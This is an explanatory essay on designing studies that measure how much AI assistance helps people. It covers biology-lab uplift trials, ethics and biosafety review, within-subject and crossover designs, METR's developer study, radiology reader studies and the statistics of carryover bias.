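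With groups of five, a difference in completions is statistically significant only if it is at least four people, so this result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should mostly give up formal hypothesis tests and aim to describe in detail how people use AI. A developer could act on such descriptions without knowing the average uplift. In their preliminary work, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

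However, description alone cannot show how large the uplift is, and a decision about whether to release a model may depend on its size. Their rule of thumb for sample size does not solve this problem either. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the study needs about 100 people with AI, which they reason should be enough to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But the chance that a person gives up is not the chance that AI leads to success. Even if the two were equal, 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, and a 95% chance would take about 300.

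Small studies also cost a lot per participant. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend watching every participant throughout, ideally with more than one observer. Even one observer per participant in the Active Site trial would have taken about 24,000 hours, or more than 11 years of full-time work. Romero-Severson and colleagues also think a good protocol is one that almost nobody can complete without AI, and that finding it would take an "immense investment" in testing candidate protocols on volunteers. They suggest instead taking a realistic protocol and making it harder with time limits, missing materials or wrong labels. The Active Site trial shows the danger of making a protocol too hard, because hardly anybody in either arm finished.

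### Models change faster than trials finish

A trial's results can also come too late. According to Righetti, AI companies usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, and four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave the AI arm two of these as they came out, so participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Anyone who finished a task in July had used neither. The paper came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

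A model can also change while keeping the same name. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had been designing a cybersecurity experiment when the model they had chosen began refusing more requests, and they could no longer get the earlier version. If such an update reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants work before the update and others after it, the trial mixes two treatments. Researchers can avoid these problems if the company agrees to keep a fixed version available for the whole study, but the result then applies to a model that most users may soon stop using.

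Testing the next model properly requires new participants, because the previous ones have already learned the tasks. If Active Site had recruited the 698 people from the calculation above in groups of 153, it would have needed five eight-week rounds. These would have taken 40 weeks, long enough for many more models to appear.

Righetti suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, while companies continue to use benchmarks on every model. The trials would show whether the benchmark scores predict what people can do. He also mentions a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models arrive, for periods when decision-makers constantly need new evidence.

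His proposal applies only if companies can meaningfully reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, it cannot recall the copies. The proposal also fails if even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable, or if the next trial is too far away.

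Running trials twice a year may be too slow to meet this last condition comfortably. If a trial starts every six months and a model is released at a random time, the next trial starts three months later on average. Its sessions take eight weeks, so the final analysis can begin about five months after the release. If the gap before publication were as long as in 2025, outsiders would learn the result almost a year after the release, though the team running the trial would know sooner. The trials would also check the benchmarks slowly, since three years would produce only six results, each with a wide confidence interval.

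Active Site has come close to this pace in recruitment. After the summer round, it advertised another from 24 September to 20 November 2026 at the same pay. Both advertisements mention about 40 people working alongside each recruit. The two rounds may belong to one study, because *Active Site*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, refers to a single new study of novices in 2026.

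That page also outlines a cheaper way to keep up with new models. A MATS trainee might use records from real participants to build a simulated laboratory, in which a person or an AI agent chooses a step and gets a result based on what happened to comparable participants. The team could test each new model in it soon after the model's release. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then turning those points into benchmarks. Both ideas depend on new users making the same kinds of mistakes as earlier ones.

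Transcripts from an earlier trial can help show whether its result still applies to newer models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2025 transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for the cloning task, 56 asked for the right DNA fragments. But many also asked for several others, and only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt. Four of those 33 used the wrong method, and 12 of the 29 who could still have succeeded did so. Choosing fragments is a purely computational step, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but only a trial with new participants can show whether better advice leads to more finished work.

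### What an ethics board checks

An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people, usually has to approve a study before any participant starts. In the United States, IRBs work mainly under federal regulations called the Common Rule. The board first decides whether the project counts as research on human subjects. A company that tests a product only to improve it may fall outside the definition, even if an academic would need approval for the same test.

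If the rules apply, the board checks that the design is sound and keeps risks to participants low, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. It also reviews how the team will choose participants, obtain informed consent, monitor safety and protect private information. The board may also consider sample size, because a trial too small to answer its question takes up people's time for little benefit.

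The amount of review depends on the risk:

| Category | Typical study | Who looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Interviews, surveys or short, harmless tasks for adults | Usually staff or a board member, who confirm the exemption |
| Expedited | Minimal-risk research of a kind on a federal list | One or more experienced board members |
| Full board | Research with more than minimal risk, or outside the other categories | A majority of the board at a meeting, including a non-scientist |

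Under expedited review, a reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. The board at Paskov and colleagues' employer confirmed that their interviews with uplift researchers were exempt.

Many short tests of people using a chatbot could qualify for an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". Under the regulation, as Fresno State reproduces it, these must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect on people. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that they will offend or embarrass participants. Eight weeks of laboratory work is too long to qualify, but an hour spent checking accounts with an AI assistant fits easily.

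The data must also meet one of three conditions, which Oregon State University reproduces. Either the researchers record answers in a way that does not identify people, or the answers would be harmless if they leaked. If the answers are both identifiable and sensitive, an IRB must carry out a limited review of how the team protects privacy and confidentiality.

### Who has to apply, and how long it takes

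The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or pays for, and many universities apply it to all their studies. Separate Food and Drug Administration rules may also cover trials of medical products. A private organization that uses private money often has no federal duty to seek review, though state law, a partner university or a journal may require it.

Los Alamos is a federal laboratory, and its own review board approved the ten-person pilot before recruitment began. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise other teams to seek formal review even where the law does not require it, because it helps establish that the research is legitimate. Active Site, whose trial had private funders, sought review from Advarra, a commercial institutional review board (IRB).

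Commercial ethics boards review studies for a fee, which is useful for organizations without a board of their own. They have an incentive to work quickly but also to keep their clients happy, so their independence depends on rules that separate review decisions from sales.

Approval times depend on the review category, the board's calendar and how many rounds of questions the board asks. Averages across boards are a poor guide to any one board, so planners should ask their chosen board how long similar applications have recently taken. For laboratory uplift studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that design, review, experiments and interpretation take "weeks to months". That looks optimistic compared with the year Active Site took.

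Waiting for approval also costs money. A team of four, at $150,000 a year each, costs about $11,500 a week, although some of them can work on software or recruitment plans in the meantime. A team cannot always use the wait to test its tasks, because piloting on outside volunteers may also need approval.

Changes to a study normally need approval too. On the second day of the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues added an easier pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks, because so few participants had met the original one. Advarra approved this and all their other amendments. If a board took three weeks to approve such a change, more than a third of an eight-week trial would pass in the meantime.

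### Chat logs, hazardous knowledge and laboratory safety

AI studies collect unusually detailed records. People may tell a chatbot about their health, employer or family while they work on an unrelated task, so removing names does not make the data anonymous. Hong and colleagues recorded conversations, searches, the programs people used and how long they spent in each. They gave every participant a code for the data and an invented name, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use.

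A consent form for such a study should explain who will read the conversations, including the company that runs the model, and cover later use by other teams. The 2025 transcripts became more valuable when researchers from SecureBio and RAND reanalysed them. Asking for permission to share is much easier before a trial than a year afterwards.

A large bonus reduces dropout, but it can also pressure someone who wants to leave into staying. In Active Site's 2026 advertisements, the maximum bonus is 37% of what a participant with full attendance could earn. Hong and colleagues told participants they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. Researchers who study employees, as in the Los Alamos study, also have to make sure people feel free to refuse their employer.

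According to a federal guidebook for IRBs, hosted by LSU, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. An IRB can therefore ask whether a task involving a virus might infect a participant, but it has no mandate to decide whether publishing the results might help a terrorist.

Active Site set up an advisory board for that purpose. Its ten members, who included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, commented on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publication and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the tested models. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. It would still be better to leave funders out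 of the decision on publication, because a result that endangers no one can still embarrass a company.

Researchers can publish the main results and share dangerous details only with readers who have a reason to see them, as some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested.

Laboratory work needs a separate safety review. Active Site obtained approval from an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which examines the organisms and equipment, and had trained safety officers watch the sessions. The tasks used human cells free of known pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that cannot copy itself unaided. Their materials were unrelated, so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues required more generally that no likely mistake should produce a hazard. This protects novices, who may mix the wrong things, but it also makes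 the work less like what an attacker would do.

### Protection and delay

There is a clear case for ethics review of the Active Site trial because its participants were beginners who worked with human cells for eight weeks, under detailed monitoring and with money at stake. An outside board could ask whether they understood the risks and were free to leave. A research team on a tight schedule has less reason to raise those questions.

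For a short online study, such as one in which participants spend an hour editing text with a chatbot, approval can take longer than the experiment, and the model may change before the first person starts. Companies can compare two versions of a product on huge numbers of users without applying to an IRB. Researchers' complaints about delay are therefore reasonable, since the burden falls on those who want to publish, and the risk to participants may be no greater than in ordinary use. A revision of the Common Rule that took effect in 2018 was meant to address such complaints by widening the exemptions and introducing limited review. It helps only where institutions use those categories instead of sending every study through a fuller process.

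Teams can reduce ethics review delays by collecting only the data they need to answer their question. A study that needs only final marks can discard the conversations and may then qualify for an exemption without limited review. A team that plans trials twice a year can also ask the board to approve one protocol for a class of models, with the same tasks, pay and safeguards, and later seek approval only for changes.

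## Testing the same person with and without AI

The accountancy trial needed 126 trainees partly because chance can put the stronger ones in one arm. This cannot happen in a within-subject design, where each participant works in every condition, here both with the assistant and without it.

### Where the saving comes from

Suppose each trainee checks one set of accounts with the assistant and another without it, and the firm subtracts her unassisted mark from her assisted mark. Her skill raises both marks equally, so it cancels out, and the difference contains only the assistant's effect on her and the noise in the two marks.

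If the marks in each condition have variance σ², and a person's two marks have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Averaged over W people, that becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/W. A between-subject trial of B people, half in each arm, estimates the same effect with variance 4σ²/B. Setting the two equal gives

W = B(1 − ρ)/2

Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, takes this formula from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney and explains its two parts. The formula divides by 2 because each person supplies two marks. It multiplies by 1 − ρ because removing what the two marks have in common reduces the number of participants needed.

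For an effect of d = 0.5, the study needs 63 trainees instead of 126 if ρ is 0, about 32 if it is 0.5 and 19 if it is 0.7. The t distribution matters more in samples this small, and using it raises the last two figures to 34 and 21. A trainee who does two sets costs $490 instead of $270, because the firm charges her recruitment fee only once. Thirty-two trainees therefore cost about $16,000, compared with $34,000 for the original 126, though someone also has to write a second set of accounts.

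The saving depends on a correlation that planners rarely know. *Blinded and unblinded sample size reestimation in crossover trials balanced for period* notes that crossover designs work well in medicine because results usually vary far more between patients than within the same patient. It also warns that variances from earlier trials can mislead, because they depend on who was allowed to take part.

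The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the same person's marks with and without AI. If AI helps some people more than others, ρ is lower than the intraclass correlation, which describes two marks from the same person under the same condition. Suppose the trainees' intraclass correlation is 0.4 and the assistant's benefit varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then ρ is only 0.275, and the trial needs 46 trainees.

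Riedl and Weidmann's estimates are even less favourable, implying that a person's answer to one question alone and to one with AI correlate at only about 0.07 on the log-odds scale. Asking one question per condition would therefore save few participants beyond the half already saved by testing everyone in both conditions. With 20 questions per condition, averaging reduces the noise and the correlation rises to about 0.28.

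### How many tasks to give each person

Suppose each person does m tasks, half in each condition. If the noise in one result has variance σₑ², the average of m/2 results has noise variance 2σₑ²/m, and the difference between two such averages has twice that. If people's own gains from AI have variance γ², the estimated uplift from N people has variance

(γ² + 4σₑ²/m)/N

More tasks per person reduce only the second term in the brackets. More people reduce both.

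Raudenbush and Liu (2000), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, derived this formula for trials at several sites where some people at each site receive the treatment. Here each person corresponds to a site, and each task to a person. They show that unless the treatment works equally well at every site, power stays below a ceiling when the number of sites is fixed, however many people each site enrols. Adding sites pushes power towards 100%.

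The table applies the formula to the 10-point gain, with a noise variance of 240 and a gain variance of 100. Using the t distribution adds about two people to each figure in the last column.

| Sets of accounts per trainee | Trainees needed, between-subject | Trainees needed, within-subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 46 |
| 4 | 70 | 27 |
| 10 | 58 | 16 |
| 20 | 54 | 12 |
| Unlimited | 52 | 8 |

Giving each person more tasks improves precision more here than in a between-subject trial, where differences in skill soon become the main source of error. If recruiting a trainee costs as much as c sets of accounts, the total cost is lowest with 2(σₑ/γ)√c sets per trainee. At c = 10, this means 16 trainees doing about ten sets each, at a total cost equivalent to 320 sets. The cheapest between-subject plan cost the equivalent of 980 sets.

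These results are sensitive to γ². Raudenbush and Liu tentatively call a gain variance "large" if it reaches 0.15 times the noise variance. In the accountancy example the ratio is 0.42, and Riedl and Weidmann's data suggest 0.24 to 0.41. A planner who uses the conventional value of 0.15 will therefore recruit too few people and give each of them too many tasks. A short task list also limits power, as it does in a between-subject trial.

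### Crossovers and Latin squares

In a two-period crossover, half the trainees, chosen at random, use the assistant in the first session and work without it in the second. The others do the reverse. Suppose practice adds 4 points to everyone's score in the second session and the assistant adds 10. Trainees who get the assistant second appear to gain 14 points from it, and the others appear to gain 6. The average of the two is 10, the assistant's true effect. If everyone had used the assistant second, the estimate would have been 14.

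Trainees cannot check the same accounts twice, because they would remember the errors, so each session needs its own set. If everyone gets set 1 first and set 2 second, a difference in difficulty cancels in the same way as practice does, so the sets need not be equally hard. Matching them is still worthwhile, because the assistant cannot raise marks on a set that is already very easy, and the cancellation is less reliable if people drop out.

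With more than two conditions, researchers can use a Latin square, which *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* describes as the extension of the crossover to several treatments. A comparison of two assistants with no assistant would look like this:

| | Session 1, set 1 | Session 2, set 2 | Session 3, set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| Group 2 | Assistant A | Assistant B | No AI |
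| Group 3 | Assistant B | No AI | Assistant A |

Every condition appears once in each row and once in each column, so no condition benefits from an easier set or a later session. At d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, this design needs 33 people, 11 in each group, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Three separate arms would need 189 people in total.

According to *Efficiency Enhancement in Testing Treatment Efficacy Across Multiple Populations*, crossovers work best for short-term responses in stable conditions with minimal carryover, meaning that an earlier test condition has little effect on performance in a later one. An afternoon of checking financial accounts may come close to this, but eight weeks of learning laboratory work does not, because participants who learn cell culture in one test condition will still know it in the next.

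The statistics blog Data Colada points out that in within-subject designs, working in both conditions can also change the effect being measured. A trainee who has just used the assistant may find the unaided session tedious and try less hard. The assistant would then appear to help more than it would if the unaided trainees had never used it.

### Randomizing each task: METR's first developer study

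Matched task sets suit a laboratory, but people at work have their own tasks to do. Researchers can let them do those tasks and randomly choose the ones for which AI is allowed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks in METR's first developer study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

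Each developer first listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without it. Only then did METR flip a simulated coin to decide whether they could use AI. (It randomized 25 early tasks in a different way, and leaving them out barely changes the result.)

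When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that another developer requested after reviewing the code.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

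METR obtained this figure from a regression, which estimates the effect of AI while allowing for the difficulty of each task:

log T = α + β × AI + λ × log F + e

T is the time the task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. The logarithms make the effect proportional, which suits a mix of tasks that take minutes and tasks that take hours. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means that tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed.

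The forecasts corrected for an imbalance in task difficulty between the two conditions. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average. But those tasks also happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, which is close to the regression's 1.19.

The forecasts also made the estimate more precise. For tasks done without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, so the forecasts account for 35% (0.59²) of the variation in time. Using them improves precision roughly as much as adding 50% more tasks. Inaccurate forecasts can still help. A developer who always guesses half the true time does so in both conditions, because nobody knew the result of the coin flip when making a forecast. The forecasts also reflected how fast each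 developer worked, so adding a separate term for each developer made little difference.

Several checks support the result. The two conditions differed substantially. In the AI condition, developers prompted no model in 16.4% of the recordings that METR labelled, and they broke the rules in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of work without AI. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' own reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, it was 21%.

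### What sixteen developers can show

The published interval treats the 246 tasks as independent. Becker and colleagues justify this on the grounds that they randomized tasks and did not draw the developers at random from a larger population. On that reading, the interval describes AI's effect on these 16 developers. Standard errors that allow for similarity between one developer's tasks gave similar intervals, and a bootstrap that resampled developers and then tasks gave a somewhat wider one.

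A claim about experienced developers in general has to allow for variation between them, and a sample of 16 gives a poor estimate of that variation. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.079 on the log scale. Suppose AI's true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2, or roughly 20%. The standard error then rises to √(0.2²/16 + 0.079²) = 0.093. Using the t distribution for 16 people, the interval runs from about 2% less time to 45% more, so it no longer excludes a small speedup. A sign test, which counts each developer once, gives a similar impression. AI appeared to slow down 12 of the 16 (p = 0.08).

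The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger. Even with the larger standard error, the 24% saving they forecast is almost five standard errors from the estimate.

A single person can change the results for a small group. One developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that developers might need more practice to benefit from it. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including that person moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

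One person's results are even less informative. Domenic Denicola, who maintains the jsdom project, completed 19 of the tasks and later wrote about them. One job with AI took him over four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had forecast, while a repair without AI took 6 minutes instead of 20. He wondered whether METR had been unlucky, but concluded that only the aggregate result has good statistical power. If the noise is similar to that in the whole study, an estimate from 19 tasks has a 95% interval from about 43% below the estimated time ratio to 75% above it.

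Becker and colleagues say their result does not show that AI fails to help most developers, or that later models would not help the developers in their study. Those developers worked on large, mature projects they knew well, which probably left AI less room to help. The tools are also long out of date. METR's second study, which used newer tools, pointed towards a speedup even though developers kept some of their tasks out of it.

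### Reader studies in radiology

Radiologists can be tested twice on the same task, unlike programmers, who know the answer once they have fixed a bug. A radiologist who read several hundred scans a month ago will probably have forgotten most of them. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists, called readers, judge the same patients' images with and without AI, some weeks apart. This removes differences between readers and differences in case difficulty from the comparison.

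The usual outcome measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An AUC is calculated from a whole set of cases, so an ordinary model with one row for every reader and case is unsuitable. The standard solution, according to an abstract on the University of Iowa website, is the method Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995. It starts with one AUC for each reader in each condition and splits it into the condition's average, the reader's general ability, the reader's particular response to that condition, and an error that comes mainly from which cases happened to be in the study.

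Because everyone reads the same cases, these errors are correlated. An unusually clear set of tumours makes all the readers look good. The method uses three covariances: Cov₁ for one reader in different conditions, Cov₂ for different readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ for different readers in different conditions. With J readers, the variance of the estimated AI effect is

(2/J)[V + E − Cov₁ + (J − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

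where V is the variance of the readers' particular responses and E is the variance of the errors. With unlimited readers, this falls only to 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), which more cases would reduce. With unlimited cases, it falls only to 2V/J, which more readers would reduce. That second limit is the γ²/N of the earlier formula under another name.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, provide free software for the calculation. Their example uses pilot data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of magnetic resonance image. It involves no AI, but the arithmetic is the same. To detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power, a study would need:

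| Design | Readers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same readers in both conditions | 5 | 213 |
| Same readers in both conditions | 6 | 170 |
| Same readers in both conditions | 8 | 134 |
| Different readers in each condition | 20 | 135 |
| Same readers, conclusion limited to these readers | 5 | 126 |
| Same readers, conclusion limited to these cases | 5 | 166 |

Adding one reader reduces the number of cases needed by 43, which is useful if radiologists are easier to find than patients with a confirmed diagnosis. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about radiologists in general. Teams with fewer should limit their claims to the readers they had, which also lowers the number of cases they need. Hillis and Schartz complain that published studies often do not state whether their conclusions extend beyond the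 readers tested. Many AI evaluations outside medicine have the same problem with their participants.

### A trial with 61 readers

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested the same readers with and without AI on a large scale in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. They recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries and used 360 examinations, 122 of them from men with clinically significant cancer.

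Twilt and colleagues randomly split the readers and examinations into six groups, each with 8 to 11 readers and 60 examinations. Each reader therefore did 120 readings, rather than the 720 needed to read every examination twice. In the first session, readers judged half their examinations with AI and half without, in alternating blocks. After four weeks, they judged the same examinations again in a new order, with the conditions swapped.

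The average AUC rose from 0.882 without AI to 0.916 with it, a gain of 0.033 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.049). With AI, readers flagged 96.8% of the cancers, up from 94.3%, and correctly cleared 50.1% of the men without significant cancer, up from 46.7%. The AUC gain was 0.053 for the 27 less experienced readers and 0.018 for the 34 experts, though this comparison was exploratory.

The study found positive uplift, but the AI system alone scored 0.947, better than the readers did with its help. Showing both results required testing the readers with and without AI and also scoring the system alone. Twilt and colleagues suggest that longer training might help readers make better use of the system. The result may not carry over to other hospitals, since most of the examinations came from centres that had also supplied data for developing the AI. The study did not measure whether AI saved time.

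Twilt and colleagues swapped the conditions within each session so that practice and memory affected both about equally. Many smaller studies do not vary the order. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists read every case unaided first and with AI two weeks later. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used the same order for 500 women's mammograms, with a one-month gap. Any improvement in such a study combines the effect of AI with the effect of reading the cases a second time.

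Some researchers deliberately put the unaided readings first. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* had five doctors read 82 radiographs in this order "to avoid bias introduced by AI exposure". The unaided readings then can't be affected by anything the doctors learn from the AI, but the AI-assisted readings get all the benefit of practice. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, radiologists judged each chest image unaided and then again with AI in the same session, and the paper acknowledges that the analysis did not control for order or repeated exposure. Having the radiologists look again at a random half of the cases without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from looking twice.

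## Learning and carryover between sessions

When all participants complete the sessions in the same order, the estimated effect of AI includes any other change between sessions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which every participant judged the first four test health claims with AI and the last four without it. In one group, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. The paper does not attribute the drop to losing the AI, because practice, fatigue or carryover could also have contributed.

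Randomizing the order removes only some of these influences. In the accountancy crossover, four things may have changed by a trainee's second session.

| What changes | Example | Does a randomized order cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at the task | She has learned where errors tend to hide | Yes, if both conditions teach her equally |
| Fatigue | She is tired of accounts | Yes, if both conditions tire her equally |
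| Practice with the AI | She knows which questions the assistant answers badly | No |
| Carryover | She reuses a checking routine the assistant showed her, or has got out of the habit of checking for herself | Only if it is equal in both directions |

Shared fatigue cancels out, as shared practice does. But if checking unaided is more tiring than checking with AI, trainees who start unaided will do worse in their AI session than shared fatigue explains, and the extra drop in performance counts as carryover.

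Researchers also have to control the order of tasks. In its first study, METR randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, but the developers chose when to do each one. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that if developers did the unaided tasks when they had more energy, work with AI would have looked slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

Practice with the AI changes the effect that the trial measures. A trainee's first hour with an assistant shows its effect on a beginner. If she alternates between working with and without it for weeks, the estimate averages over her whole learning curve and may describe neither a beginner nor an experienced user.

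### How carryover biases the estimate

Let μ be the average unaided mark in the first session, π the change that everyone shares in the second, and δ the true effect of the assistant. An earlier AI session adds cₐ to a later unaided mark, and an earlier unaided session adds cₛ to a later AI-assisted mark. The expected marks are:

| Order | Session 1 | Session 2 | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
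| AI first | μ + δ | μ + π + cₐ | δ − π − cₐ |
| Unaided first | μ | μ + π + δ + cₛ | δ + π + cₛ |

Averaging the last column gives

estimate = δ − (cₐ − cₛ)/2

The shared practice effect π cancels out, but half the difference between the two carryovers remains. Suppose the assistant adds 10 points and practice adds 4. Trainees who start with the assistant learn methods that raise their later unaided marks by 6, while starting unaided raises later assisted marks by 2. The measured gain from the assistant is then 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 in the first group and 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 in the second. Their average is 8, which is 2 points below the true effect.

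Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the same result for survey experiments. They stress that the two carryovers need only be equal on average, not zero. They also show that recruiting more people makes matters worse in one respect, by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number.

In many drug trials, only carryover from the active drug is a concern. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that an active drug may affect the next period, whereas a placebo is unlikely to. In an AI evaluation, unaided work can also affect the next period, because people learn from it.

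The sign of the difference also matters. If using the assistant instead lowers later unaided marks by 6, with cₛ still 2, the trial's estimate is 14 points. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) shows that carryover that hides part of an effect reduces power, while carryover in the other direction can produce false positives. For example, an assistant that gave no benefit during use but lowered later unaided marks by 6 points would appear to add 3.

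Even the practice effect cancels only if both orders get equal weight. If 20 trainees finish the AI-first order and 14 finish the other, averaging all 34 differences leaves 0.7 of the 4 practice points in the estimate. The analyst can avoid this by averaging the differences within each order and then taking the midpoint of the two averages. The regression that Liu and Zhang recommend does this.

### Why a test for carryover should not choose the analysis

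Each trainee's total mark covers one assisted and one unaided session, in either order. Apart from chance, the average totals for the two orders therefore differ only by cₐ − cₛ, which suggests a two-stage procedure. The analyst first tests whether the average totals differ. If they do, she discards the second session and compares the first sessions as a between-subject trial. Otherwise, she uses both sessions.

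The totals include all the differences in skill that the crossover was meant to remove, which weakens the test. With 34 trainees and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's marks, the difference in totals has a standard error of 11.9 points. A carryover difference of 20 points would cancel the assistant's 10-point benefit, and the test would miss it about 60% of the time.

Liu and Zhang show that the carryover test usually has less power than a simple comparison of the first sessions. This holds when people's results are positively correlated across sessions and the carryover difference is no larger than the effect. A study large enough for a trustworthy carryover test therefore doesn't need the second session.

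The statistician Peter Freeman identified the other, less obvious weakness in 1989. The procedure tends to switch to the between-subject comparison when chance differences between the groups have biased that comparison. Suppose the stronger trainees happen to be assigned to the AI-first group. Their higher totals look like carryover, so the analyst compares the groups on the first session alone. But the stronger trainees also score higher in that session, which looks like uplift.

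*Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) reports 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients, in which the treatments were equally good and nothing carried over. About 50 trials should have shown a significant effect by chance. The ordinary crossover analysis produced 50, but the two-stage procedure, which compares only the first sessions when a carryover test is significant, produced 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and the first-session comparison was also significant in 48 of those.

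Confidence intervals from this procedure also contain the true effect less often than they should. In Liu and Zhang's calculations, based on a real survey experiment, a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when there was no carryover difference, but only 43.3% of the time when the difference was 0.19 points on a three-point scale.

Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, complains that researchers still use the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Similar reasoning appears in AI studies. *SmartWalkCoach* (2026), which tested an AI companion for walkers, takes the lack of a significant interaction as a sign that carryover is not a problem. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of AI coding with 16 people, is more careful. It found no significant differences between first and second sessions in five questionnaire scores, but says its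 sample is too small to rule out learning or carryover. With 16 people, a study has 80% power only to detect a shared change of about 0.75 standard deviations or more.

Liu and Zhang suggest asking instead how large the carryover difference would have to be to overturn the result. For a significant estimate with test statistic t (the estimate divided by its standard error), the answer is

2(1 − 1.96/|t|) × estimate

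If the 34 trainees show a gain of 10 points with a standard error of 3.4, this comes to about 6.6 points. The firm then has to judge whether cₛ could plausibly exceed cₐ by that much, for instance because trainees who start with the assistant stop checking for themselves.

In eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated carryover difference averaged 35% of the effect in absolute value. Overturning the results would have required a difference of 117% of the effect, on average. This is reassuring for survey experiments, but an afternoon with an AI assistant gives people far more to learn than a survey does, so the 35% figure is a poor guide for planning studies of that kind.

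### What a break can and cannot remove

Drug researchers deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout period. They may set its length from the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it (*Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*), but there is no equivalent figure for a skill.

A cure is a closer medical parallel to learning. *Best Practices for Microbiome Study Design in Companion Animal Research* warns that treatments such as surgery or vaccination are certain to carry over, because they alter the animal permanently. Similarly, someone who has learned to reconcile a set of accounts will not return to her starting point after a month's break. A break does help her recover from fatigue, and it helps her forget particular cases, which is why radiology studies use one. Shi, in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effects and Power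 Considerations in Crossover Trials*, also identifies behavioural carryover as a case where a washout may not be enough.

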